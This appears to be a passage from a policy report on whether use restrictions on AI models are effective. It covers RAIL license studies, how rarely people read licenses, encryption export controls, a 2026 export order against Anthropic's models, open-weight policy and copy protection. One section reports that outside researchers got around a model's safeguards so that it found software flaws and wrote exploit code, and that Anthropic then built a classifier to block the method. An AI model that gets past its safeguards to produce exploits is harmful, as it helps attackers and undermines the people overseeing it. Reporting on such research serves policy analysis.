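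The interviews are good evidence of how these eleven people explained their decisions. Even if the leaders were wrong to fear a fork, that fear stopped them from trying a filter. The interviews are much weaker evidence about misuse, because the researchers recruited participants through the project's chat server, and anyone making forbidden videos had good reason not to volunteer. The researchers also caution that people's accounts of themselves may not match their behavior, and that other open-source communities may differ.

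### Developers who chose RAIL licenses

For their 2024 paper, McDuff and colleagues held 30-minute interviews with four developers who, unlike the deepfake project's leaders, had decided to restrict how their projects could be used. All four had released a project under a RAIL license in the previous two years. Their work covered language models, programming models, robotics and computer vision, and they averaged 18 years of experience in AI since graduating.

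The developers wanted to share their work but worried about how others might use it, and they found that ordinary open-source licenses did not address this. A roboticist, for example, wanted terms about injuring people and destroying property, since a robot can do both. The developers also found it hard to write their own terms. One said licensing was outside the team's expertise and would have taken resources it didn't have. Another avoided modifying an existing license because users would struggle to tell the modified version from the original.

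McDuff and colleagues asked what the developers thought the restrictions would achieve, but none of their nine prepared questions was about whether anyone had broken the terms. All four participants had already chosen a RAIL license, so the interviews can help explain why these licenses appeal to some developers but not why others reject them.

The team built a free online generator to make licenses easier to write. Users first choose whether to allow open use, research use only or proprietary use. They then choose whether the license covers a model, source code, an application or some combination. Finally, they can add any of 15 optional restrictions to the 10 mandatory ones.

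The generator went online on March 13, 2024. McDuff and colleagues report that people had used it to create 308 licenses by May 16, 2025, excluding obvious tests. Projects that used these licenses include a 3D model from the game company Roblox, language models from the chipmaker AMD and a computer-vision system for monitoring salmon. The total is small compared with the tens of thousands of RAIL models on Hugging Face.

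Research-only licenses were the most popular, so many users of the license generator wanted to exclude commercial users as well as harmful uses. More than half of the licenses covered models, and nearly half covered source code, which OpenRAIL-M leaves unrestricted. But users tended to choose the fewest restrictions for source code and the most for models.

The most common clauses banned deliberate deception, breaking the law and creating malware. The least common concerned activities that risk death or injury. McDuff and colleagues suggest that people find it harder to imagine a text generator causing physical harm. The license generator put its 10 mandatory clauses into every license, so only the frequencies of the 15 optional clauses can reflect users' preferences. About half of the users customized the list, and the rest accepted the restrictions the research team had chosen.

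These records are more reliable than interviews as evidence of what developers chose, because they show what developers did rather than how they later explained it. But creating a license takes a few clicks, and a developer who creates one may never publish anything under it or check whether anyone complies.

### How often people open license terms

Developers may choose license restrictions carefully, but almost no users will see them. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) used browsing records to follow 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two of every 1,000 shoppers opened the license agreement, and most of them read only a small part of it.

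The team's earlier working paper, *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2009), describes the method in more detail and uses a slightly smaller sample. The researchers could see every page people visited and how long they stayed. They separated likely buyers from people who had come for other reasons, such as finding a manual, and counted how many likely buyers kept the license open for at least one second. About 0.1% or 0.2% did, however strictly the researchers defined a likely buyer.

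Bakos and colleagues tested the theory that a small group of careful readers protects everyone else, because a seller will improve unfair software terms for all customers if enough of them refuse to buy. They found far too few readers for this to work. They estimated that a seller would lose less money by giving up every customer who read the license than by offering maintenance and support to all customers.

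Use restrictions would need even more readers than warranties do, because they limit what the user does. A customer who reads a warranty carefully can push the company to improve it for everyone, but reading Attachment A doesn't inform the next person who downloads the model.

Making a license easier to find may not help much. Marotta-Wurgler's *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* found that displaying a software license more prominently had little effect on how many shoppers read it. Those who read it were just as likely to buy the product when the terms were one-sided.

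*The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2016) tested whether people would notice an outrageous term if they had to pass through it, which browsing records can't show. The study invited 543 undergraduates to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. Its terms of service required users to hand over their first-born child and said the site would share their data with the US National Security Agency. The first-born clause covered children born as late as 2050, according to Sovern, who quoted it on a consumer-law blog.

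About three quarters of the students agreed to the privacy policy without opening it. They all had to go through the terms of service page, which would have taken about 16 minutes to read, but half spent 14 seconds or less on it. In the end, 93% accepted the terms, and 98% missed the planted clauses.

*Older Adults and “the Biggest Lie on the Internet”* (2022) repeated the experiment with 500 Americans aged 50 and over. This time the terms required participants to give up a kidney or another "redundant organ". Participants spent an average of 81 seconds on a text that takes at least 16 minutes to read, and 83.4% accepted it.

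| Study | People | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Browsing records (Bakos and colleagues) | 48,154 monthly visitors to software sites | 0.1–0.2% of shoppers opened the license |
| First experiment (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch) | 543 undergraduates | 74% skipped the privacy policy; 93% accepted the terms of service |
| Second experiment (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch) | 500 people aged 50 and over | 77.6% skipped the privacy policy; 83.4% accepted the terms of service |

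People greatly overstate how much they read. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch cite a survey in which 65% of people over 50 said they read privacy policies, yet more than three quarters of their own participants in that age group skipped one. Developers who say in interviews or surveys that they check licenses may also overstate how often they do so.

The two methods have different weaknesses, but both suggest that clicking "I agree" is very weak evidence that someone knows the terms. The second experiment used a paid online panel, whose members may have rushed through the terms to finish the survey. The shoppers in the browsing study were considering a real purchase, but they did not have to open the license, and some may have read it after installing the software. Programmers choosing a model for a product may read more than consumers do, but neither study included a comparable group.

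People can also comply with terms they have never read. Someone who uses Stable Diffusion to make birthday cards follows its license without opening it, and people don't need to read Attachment A to know that harassment is wrong. Reading matters most for restrictions that well-meaning people wouldn't guess. For example, a developer might build a chatbot that gives medical advice, or publish machine-written articles without labeling them, and not realize that OpenRAIL-M forbids both.

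Publishers could make these less obvious restrictions more visible by showing the text on screen. In a smaller experiment that Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch describe, almost 80% of 64 people ticked a box to accept a policy without opening the link to it. People who saw the 451-word policy directly spent close to a minute on it. The thirteen restrictions in OpenRAIL-M are short enough for a model hub to display this way before a download.

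### Companies whose lawyers read the terms

Unlike individual shoppers, large companies pay people to read licenses. *The Law Doesn't Work Like a Computer* (Wintersgill, Stalnaker and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 30 US lawyers and other specialists in open-source licensing, then interviewed 16 of them. It covered ordinary software licenses, not RAIL licenses.

Eighteen of the 30 respondents said that a client or employer had delayed development or a release because licensed software had been used improperly. In eight cases the company had to re-engineer the software. These are self-reports, but they describe specific, costly events, so they are stronger evidence than a general statement that licenses matter.

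The lawyers often disagreed or were unsure about what licenses require. For instance, version 2 of the GPL applies to any work "based on the Program", but it is unclear whether this includes a separate program that only calls GPL code while running. Few US courts have ruled on such questions, so lawyers rely on the Free Software Foundation's published answers and on common practice among programmers, though a judge might not accept either. One interviewee said that because "the letter of the law is too vague", he could advise clients only on how to meet community practice.

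Many lawyers respond to this uncertainty by telling clients to avoid gray areas, even when they have a good legal argument. Companies turn this advice into internal rules that sort licenses into those engineers may use freely, those that need a lawyer's approval and those to avoid. Google, for example, has long barred its engineers from using code under the AGPL. The license requires sharing source code with people who use the software over a network, which is a serious risk for a business built on online services.

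Vendors such as Artifex profit from this caution by selling exemptions from copyleft terms. Nineteen of the people Wintersgill and colleagues surveyed had experience requesting or negotiating some kind of license exception. A company with a lawyer can thus reject the software, pay for different terms or comply, and only complying leads to the sharing of source code that the AGPL was written to bring about.

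A RAIL license could have a similar effect. A former in-house lawyer told Wintersgill and colleagues that even a harmless-looking license needs extra review if it is unfamiliar. This is a problem for the license generator because each developer can choose a different set of restrictions, although the standard wording should make review easier. A bank's lawyers might reject a model because they can't tell what its license counts as harming others, and choose one under Apache 2.0 instead. The license would have changed the bank's choice of model without preventing any harassment, because the bank wasn't planning to use the model for that.

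A written policy also doesn't prove that employees follow it. The head of one technology company's open-source office said developers took unlicensed code from GitHub every week, wrongly assuming that anything posted there was free to use. Several respondents thought violations were very common, and one said very small companies couldn't afford any compliance work. Wintersgill and colleagues emailed lawyers at the largest US firms, using a list of 724 addresses, but none completed the survey. Their respondents came through professional networks and mailing lists, and may take open-source licenses more seriously than most lawyers do.

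Companies that enforce their policies depend heavily on software that scans a product for other people's code. Twenty-one of the 30 respondents used such tools, which find components fairly well but often misidentify their licenses.

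## Export controls on encryption code and on AI models

Companies follow license terms partly because their lawyers fear a civil suit. In the early 1990s, an American who exported encryption software without permission risked up to ten years in prison. Like today's AI developers, the US government was trying to control something anyone could copy, but it had much stronger means of enforcement and kept trying for decades.

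Export controls require people to get a government license before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge to foreigners. They mostly limit who may receive the material, whereas a use restriction limits what the recipient does with it.

### Encryption on the munitions list

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In 1954 the US government added encryption to the Munitions List, its register of military goods, and companies needed a State Department license to export anything on the list. At first almost all the customers for encryption were armies and governments. Later, banks wanted it for wire transfers, and computer makers such as IBM applied for export licenses case by case.

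Personal computers made this system much harder to run. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, wrote PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program for encrypting email and files. Other people posted it on the internet, and copies soon reached other countries. US law restricted exports but not imports, so volunteers could keep developing PGP abroad and Americans could download the new versions. Version 2.0 was released from Amsterdam and Auckland in September 1992.

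The Customs Service began a criminal investigation of Zimmermann in 1993, and prosecutors closed it in January 1996 without charging anyone. Investigators could not recall the copies already abroad, but Zimmermann faced a possible prison sentence for three years, which may have discouraged other programmers from publishing similar work.

### The same code in a book and on a disk

In 1994 Phil Karn, a Qualcomm engineer, asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that includes the source code of several encryption programs. The department replied that it had no jurisdiction over the book. Karn then asked about a floppy disk containing the same code, and the department ruled that the disk was a munition.

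The government restricted export of the disk, reasoning that each program on it had its own file, which a user could easily turn into working software. Karn sued, pointing out that anyone abroad could type or scan the code from the printed pages. In March 1996 a federal judge in Washington dismissed his case, accepting that the government was restricting the disk because of what the code could do, not the ideas it expressed. An appeals court sent the case back in 1997 after the rules changed, and never decided whether the distinction made sense.

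PGP's developers showed how little the distinction achieved. In 1997 they exported the source code of version 5.0 as printed books. More than 70 volunteers in Europe spent over 1,000 hours scanning the pages and correcting the errors. Nobody had to repeat this work, because everyone else could copy the finished files.

### The Bernstein and Junger rulings

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, invented an encryption method called Snuffle. According to an article in Lawfare, the State Department refused to let him share the source code or the academic paper describing the method. He sued in 1995, arguing that the First Amendment protected both.

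The trial judge, Marilyn Hall Patel, ruled in 1996 that source code is speech and that the licensing system was a prior restraint, a requirement to get government permission before speaking. US courts rarely allow prior restraints. In May 1999, two of three judges on a Ninth Circuit panel agreed with her. They reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations, and objected that officials could refuse a license without following clear standards or facing effective court review.

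The Ninth Circuit withdrew this decision a few months later so that a larger panel could rehear the case, although people often cite it as establishing that code is speech. The government then loosened its rules, and the rehearing never took place. In 2003 a judge dismissed what was left of the case and told Bernstein to come back if the government made a "concrete threat".

A stronger precedent came from a lawsuit by Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio who wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. In 1997 officials told him that he could export a printed chapter containing the code but would need a license to export the same chapter in electronic form. The Sixth Circuit ruled in April 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that courts should consider what code does when they decide how far the government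 may regulate it. The government had changed its rules by then, so the court sent the case back without deciding whether the license requirement was constitutional.

### The 1996 transfer and the 2000 relaxation

In November 1996, President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list of civilian goods with possible military uses. Exporters could now sell products with somewhat longer keys if they promised to add "key recovery", a way for the authorities to obtain a user's key. The new rules still treated printed code more leniently than electronic code.

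In January 2000 the Commerce Department dropped most of its remaining controls on encryption exports. Companies could export ordinary consumer products with keys of any length after a single review. Programmers could publish encryption source code online if they notified the government, and since 2021 they have had to notify it only when the code uses non-standard methods. Exporters still need licenses for military encryption and for some destinations.

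The lawsuits contributed to this change, but so did software companies that were losing foreign sales, banks and shops that needed secure websites, and the supply of encryption from other countries. We cannot separate their effects. The government changed its rules before any appeals court issued a final judgment against the old ones.

### How encryption returned to Kerberos

Kerberos is a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that lets people prove their identity to computers on a network. Version 4, released in 1989, relied on the Data Encryption Standard (DES), an encryption method the US government had published. MIT could not freely export a program containing DES, so it prepared a version for foreign users, called Bones, without the encryption functions. It also removed every command that called those functions, so that nobody could simply plug in a replacement.

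Eric Young, an Australian programmer, put the commands back and wrote his own DES library, libdes. He called the combined program eBones. Programmers at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm then built their own version of Kerberos on eBones, so Europeans had working encryption in Kerberos years before the US relaxed its rules.

Young also used libdes in SSLeay, a free library that he and Tim Hudson released in 1995 for SSL, the protocol that then protected web connections. The two stopped developing it in late 1998 when they went to work for the security company RSA, and other programmers forked it under the name OpenSSL. By 2014 OpenSSL was the usual encryption library for the two server programs that ran about two thirds of active websites.

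OpenSSL therefore inherited Young's DES code, not the Kerberos program. The export rules created a need for DES code from outside the United States, and Young, who met that need, went on to help write software that much of the web adopted. He might have written an SSL library even if MIT had been free to export Kerberos.

MIT had removed a function, and Young had to write an encryption library to replace it. Someone who forks an image generator to remove a filter has an easier job, because deleting code usually takes less skill than writing such a library.

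### Short keys in ordinary products

The controls had more effect on people who never looked for strong encryption. In 1992 the government agreed to let companies easily export software with 40-bit keys, and mass-market products adopted that length. A key is a string of ones and zeros, and an attacker can try every possible key. Each additional bit doubles the number of keys to try.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try every key at a billion a second |
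|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 2⁴⁰, about 1.1 trillion | About 18 minutes |
| 56 bits | 2⁵⁶, about 72,000 trillion | About 2.3 years |
| 128 bits | 2¹²⁸, about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | About 10²² years |

On average, an attacker finds the key after trying half the possible keys. Ordinary computers in the 1990s could not test a billion keys a second, but 40-bit keys were already too short to be secure. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, used about 120 workstations and a few larger machines to break a 40-bit message from Netscape's web browser in eight days. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that also supported Bernstein's lawsuit, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours.

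Netscape offered a US edition of its browser with 128-bit keys and an international edition with 40-bit keys. The US edition took more effort to get, and most users, even in the United States, ended up with the international one. The international edition of Lotus Notes, an office program, used 64-bit keys but gave the National Security Agency (NSA) 24 bits of each key, so the agency had to guess only the other 40.

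Foreigners who wanted strong encryption could get it. For example, a free program called Fortify converted Netscape's international edition to full strength. In 1999, Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, and at least 167 of the products used strong methods. In 2016, Schneier, Kathleen Seidel and Saranya Vijayakumar counted 865 products worldwide, 546 of them from outside the United States. About a third of the foreign products were open source.

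The two surveys used different methods, so the drop from 805 to 546 doesn't mean foreign supply shrank. Neither survey counted users, and a browser like Netscape could reach more people than hundreds of specialist products, so its default key length mattered a lot. The controls failed to keep strong encryption from people who knew they needed it, and left many others with encryption that was easy to break.

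### FREAK and Logjam

Some of the weak encryption stayed in use long after the rules that produced it. When a browser connects to a secure website, the browser and the site first agree on an encryption method. In the 1990s the designers of SSL added weak "export-grade" options so that exported products could connect to other software. Few people needed these options after 2000, but many servers continued to accept them.

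In March 2015 a team from the French research institute INRIA, Microsoft Research and the Spanish institute IMDEA announced a weakness called FREAK. An attacker between a browser and a website could alter their opening messages so that the server offered a short, export-grade RSA key. A bug made some browsers accept this key even though they had asked for a full-strength one. The attacker could then break the key in about seven hours with roughly $100 of rented computing power. Many servers kept using the same key, so breaking it once could expose many connections.

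Researchers at the University of Michigan scanned the web and found that 36.7% of secure servers with browser-trusted certificates were vulnerable, as were 26.3% of all secure servers. The vulnerable sites included the NSA's. The bug also affected OpenSSL, a library that began outside the reach of US export controls but had still adopted the weak options those controls required.

Two months later, another team announced Logjam, a similar attack on Diffie–Hellman exchange, a different way of agreeing on a key. It exploited a flaw in the protocol, so it did not require a browser bug. About 8.4% of the million most popular websites were vulnerable. Most of the vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit number for the exchange. After a week of preparation for that number, the researchers could break a single connection in about a minute.

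These figures count the servers that an attacker could have exploited, not the attacks that took place. But they show that developers can leave a government-imposed weakness in software for 15 years after the government stops requiring it.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

On June 9, 2026, the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two hosted versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a license before giving any foreign national access to either version.

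News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

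Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can send to tell a company, in confidence, that it now needs a license for a particular export. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that such letters take effect immediately, without the public comment period that a new regulation normally requires, and that the bureau had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China.

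For its legal authority, the letter cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on exports that might help the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it odd to cite the regulation, because the order applied to all foreign nationals and the letter did not explain how the models would help military intelligence. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for its concern, but calls the order's worldwide reach unprecedented.

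### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Suppose a Canadian in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question and a server in the United States sends back the answer. The order treated such an exchange as an export, even though the Canadian never receives the weights or source code. If the Canadian asked the question while visiting New York, the order would rely on the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as exporting it to that person's home country.

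The bureau's earlier positions make this hard to defend. Mayer Brown points to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau said that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. In 2016 the bureau also said that theoretical or potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access, a bill that would have little purpose if the bureau already had that power.

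The government could answer that remote users can extract much of what makes a model valuable through distillation, which involves sending it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. *Harvard Law Review* replies that programmers can sometimes reconstruct the source code of ordinary software from its object code, yet the deemed-export rule excludes object code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation may not make access to a model a controlled release.

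Rozenshtein, who teaches law at the University of Minnesota, suggests another argument for the government. Export law defines "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use certain controlled items. An answer containing a working cyberattack might qualify, and the provider certainly releases its answers to users. But the order named no dangerous category of answer, and it also blocked foreigners from using the models for tasks such as writing birthday cards or answering tax questions. To justify such a broad ban, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate dangerous requests from harmless ones.

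Members of Congress objected on June 18, writing to Lutnick that the order appeared to be a significant new use of export powers, according to *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). On June 23 Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's legal authority.

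### What changed before the government withdrew the order

The order came after researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors, reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the method made a cyberweapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic described the method as a narrow trick that uncovered a few minor software flaws.

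*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models and found that many weaker ones could identify the flaws. Every model it tried could write the exploit code, including Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of open-weight models. If these tests are right, the order restricted little that foreigners could not get elsewhere. Anthropic was testing its own product during a dispute, but outsiders could repeat the comparison with other models.

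Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, to catch the method in the report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that method more than 99% of the time and passes blocked requests to an older model, but also stops more harmless programming work. The Commerce Department's testing center tried both the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, judged them extraordinarily strong.

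For future models, the company also promised to give the government earlier access for testing, report serious safeguard failures quickly, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that on June 26 Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, citing "significant progress" in the talks. The same day, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. According to Mayer Brown, it did so at the government's request.

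Lutnick withdrew the whole license requirement on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce. In 18 days, the government had won a new safeguard and wider access to future models without having to defend its legal theory in court. It could do this because both models were hosted, so Anthropic could change them for every user at once.

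The Commerce Department was no longer restricting access to either model in December 2026. No court appears to have decided whether using a hosted model is an export, and the Remote Access Security Act does not appear to have become law. Another developer that received such a letter would face the same uncertainty.

### How export rules treat published weights

If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on June 9, shutting down its servers three days later would not have affected anyone who had downloaded them. Export rules generally do not cover technology and software, including model weights, once someone has made them available to the public without restrictions on passing them on.

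It is unclear whether RAIL licenses meet that last condition, because their flow-down clause restricts the terms on which people may pass on a model. Copyleft licenses also set terms for redistribution, and exporters routinely treat copyleft software as published. A RAIL license would therefore probably not bring a freely downloadable model back under export control, though the wording leaves some doubt.

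The government has tried to control model weights directly only once, in January 2025, when the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule put the weights of the largest closed models on the control list but excluded models whose weights anyone could download. A model could therefore need a license while its weights were private but not after its developer published them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticizes this exclusion for leaving most open-source AI development uncontrolled.

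The exclusion makes more sense as a concession to the limits of licensing. Officials can stop a company from sending a private file to a foreign buyer, but they cannot retrieve a public file from thousands of computers. Still, the exclusion could have encouraged developers to publish models they might otherwise have kept private.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was dropping the rule, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it in November 2026. According to the bureau, nobody had ever enforced the rule, so it was never tested in practice.

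Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Advanced chips are the obvious candidate, because people can't copy a chip the way they copy a file. The November 2026 rule requires a license to export such chips to overseas data centers that rent significant computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The rule took effect on November 19, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

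The new rule concerns remote access, but the license requirement applies to shipments of physical chips, so the bureau did not need to claim that renting a computer over the internet is an export. This approach can make it harder for a Chinese company to train its next model, but it does not restrict weights the company has already published.

### Proposals to restrict open-weight models

Chinese open-weight models were the main subject of the US debate in 2026. Tech Policy Press's *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* reports that some administration officials suggested export controls and other restrictions on these models, in retaliation for the alleged distillation of American models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "open source is not open season on American IP", a remark quoted in Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026).

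Some opponents of open weights also argue that free models will destroy the income that American companies need to develop better ones. *Truth on the Market* replies that customers will keep paying for the best closed models if they are worth more, and that if customers switch, that is ordinary competition. Competition does not make a dangerous model safer, so this reply addresses the commercial argument but not the concern about misuse.

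An export license cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing weights on a Chinese server. The US government could restrict what American companies sell to that company, or try to stop Americans from hosting and using its models, but people elsewhere could still download them. One article in Just Security predicts that export controls on open models would be porous and ineffective, and another warns that shutting down American open-weight development would send universities, startups and governments to Chinese models.

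The encryption history supports both predictions, but a leading AI model is harder to replace than encryption code. Young could write a DES library alone from a published standard, whereas training a leading model takes enormous computing power. Few organizations could replace a model that American developers withheld, but several Chinese companies can, and they already publish their models' weights.

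*Tech Policy Press* calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but argues that their developers, like developers of closed models, should have to reduce foreseeable risks. Developers of open-weight models would have to do this before release, for example by testing the model or removing dangerous material from the training data.

Federal policy moved toward protecting open models. In August 2026 the White House planned to exempt lower-cost open models from its voluntary review of advanced AI, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). In September Congress advanced a bill to promote American open-source models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones (*Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, The Star, 2026). The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposed a legal safe harbor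 for open weights in *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026).

A Senate draft could lead in the other direction by giving the federal government power to block unsafe models, Stan reported in September (*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). This power would matter most for open-weight models if officials could use it before release. On December 2, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was still urging lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, 2026). At that point, no federal rule appeared to bar American developers from publishing weights.

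### Whether weights are protected speech

A law that required a license to publish weights would face the argument Bernstein and Junger made about source code, that it is speech. If weights are speech, the government would need a strong justification for making developers ask permission before publishing them.

The courts in both cases relied on the fact that people read and write source code to communicate ideas. The main difficulty in extending the rulings to weights is that nobody writes weights by hand, and a programmer who opens a file of them sees only numbers with no obvious meaning. Developers can also publish a paper explaining how a model works without releasing its weights. Henderson and Lemley likewise argued against copyright in weights because nobody writes them by hand.

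Defenders of speech protection can answer that researchers do learn from weights, by examining and altering them to find out how models work. A contributor to Lawfare makes a broader claim, that language models deserve the strongest First Amendment protection because they are models of human expression. The contributor concedes that this is contestable and that governments could still regulate AI systems. The claim also fits a model that writes essays better than one that forecasts the weather, which has a weaker connection to human expression.

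Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* considers SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Its contributors disagreed about whether the bill was good policy but agreed that the free-speech objection to it was "quite weak". Critics of the bill had compared model weights to the source code in *Bernstein*. The Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion in that case, so the comparison is less useful in court than the case's fame suggests.

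Even if a court agreed that model weights are speech, developers might not have a right to publish them. Under *Junger*, the court would also consider what the weights do. The government could argue that it was restricting a model's ability to produce cyberattacks, regardless of any ideas the model might express. It would have a stronger case for a narrow rule about a demonstrated danger than for a ban on all large models.

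The procedure for imposing a control might matter as much as what it covers. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should still include First Amendment protections. The Ninth Circuit panel in *Bernstein* objected to officials' broad discretion and the lack of effective court review. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic took effect at once, gave no reasons and applied "until further notice". If a court accepted that weights are speech, a similar letter forbidding a developer to publish them would be open to the same objections. As of December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether weights are speech.

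## Copy protection and checks built into software tools

Film studios, record labels and game publishers have long had the same problem as developers of open-weight models, because anyone who has a copy can pass it on. They have tried to control those copies with technical locks known as digital rights management (DRM). Economists have measured how some of these locks affected sales, but there is no such evidence for AI licenses.

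### How a digital lock works

Ordinary encryption protects a message from outsiders, who don't have the key. With digital rights management (DRM), the publisher distrusts the recipient. A DVD player has to unlock a film to show it, so the key must be inside a device the customer has. The manufacturer can hide the key in a chip or in complicated code, but a customer with enough skill and time can find it, or copy the film after the player has unlocked it.

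Early computer games used simpler locks. *The Secret of Monkey Island* came with a wheel of faces that players had to line up to get a code (*Guideline for the Production of Digital Rights Management (DRM)*, 2023). Anyone with a copy of the wheel could play a copied game.

The internet made the problem worse for publishers because only one person has to break the copy protection. Four Microsoft engineers argued in a 2002 paper that some users would always extract an unlocked copy, and that file sharing would then bring it to everyone else. A fork of an AI tool with the filter removed spreads the same way.

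Publishers can repair some copy protection after a key leaks. Blu-ray discs use a system that lets a licensing body cancel a leaked key, so that new discs no longer work with it. In 2007 someone published one of the system's keys online. The licensing body demanded that the news site Digg remove it, but users reposted it so many times that Digg gave up deleting it. Canceling the key protected later discs but not those already in shops.

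A publisher can avoid the problem by keeping part of the product on its own servers. Nobody can play World of Warcraft from the disc alone, because Blizzard's servers run the game world. Providers of hosted AI models have the same advantage.

### DeCSS and the anti-circumvention rule

Publishers knew that locks would fail, so they asked for laws against breaking them. A 1996 copyright treaty required its members to provide legal remedies against circumventing technical protections. The United States implemented this requirement in 1998 through the DMCA's anti-circumvention rule. The rule's ban on tools for breaking locks matters more in practice than its ban on breaking them, because most customers can't break a lock without a tool. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt certain kinds of bypassing, but not the distribution of tools.

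DVDs were the first major test. The film industry encrypted them with 40-bit keys, a length that US export rules then favored, and gave keys only to manufacturers who accepted its terms. In October 1999 Jon Lech Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, published DeCSS, a program that unlocked the discs. He and two anonymous collaborators had built it using a key from a poorly protected software player. Supporters said Linux users needed such a program because no licensed player ran on Linux.

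Eight studios sued the hacker magazine *2600*, which had posted DeCSS on its website. In August 2000, a federal judge in New York ordered the magazine to remove the program and stop deliberately linking to other copies. The Second Circuit upheld the order in November 2001. It accepted that code is speech, as the Sixth Circuit had in Peter Junger's case, but held that the DMCA targeted the program's function rather than its expression. Norwegian courts acquitted Johansen twice in 2003.

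The studios won their US case, but DeCSS stayed available. Protesters printed the code on T-shirts, and people abroad kept hosting it. Free players that could open DVDs soon became common. US DVD sales still kept growing for several years after the copy protection was broken.

The law had more effect on companies. In 2004 a court ordered 321 Studios to stop selling its DVD-copying software, and the company closed that year. In 2008 RealNetworks, a large media-software company, released a program that saved DVDs to a hard drive and put a new lock on the copies. A judge blocked it in 2009. The next year RealNetworks abandoned the program and paid the studios $4.5 million in legal costs. Customers could find free tools online, but no mainstream company could safely sell one or build one into a popular product.

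Some manufacturers tried to use the rule to control ordinary products. Lexmark sued the maker of a chip that let its printers accept other companies' toner cartridges. The Sixth Circuit rejected that use in 2004 because the chip gave customers access to a printer they had bought, not to a creative work. The case suggests that the law may not protect every check AI developers build into their software, and Henderson and Lemley doubt that the rule covers a model's trained refusals.

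### The value of a twelve-week delay

Denuvo, copy-protection software introduced in 2014 for PC games, offers the best measure of what temporary protection is worth. It ties each copy of a game to the buyer's computer and spreads its checks through the game's code. Pirates eventually crack it in many games, but publishers still pay for it.

William Volckmann, an economist at the University of North Carolina, studied 86 games with Denuvo that came out on the Steam store between September 2014 and the end of 2022. Steam doesn't publish sales figures, so he estimated changes in revenue from the number of new user reviews and, for single-player games, the average number of active players, according to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*.

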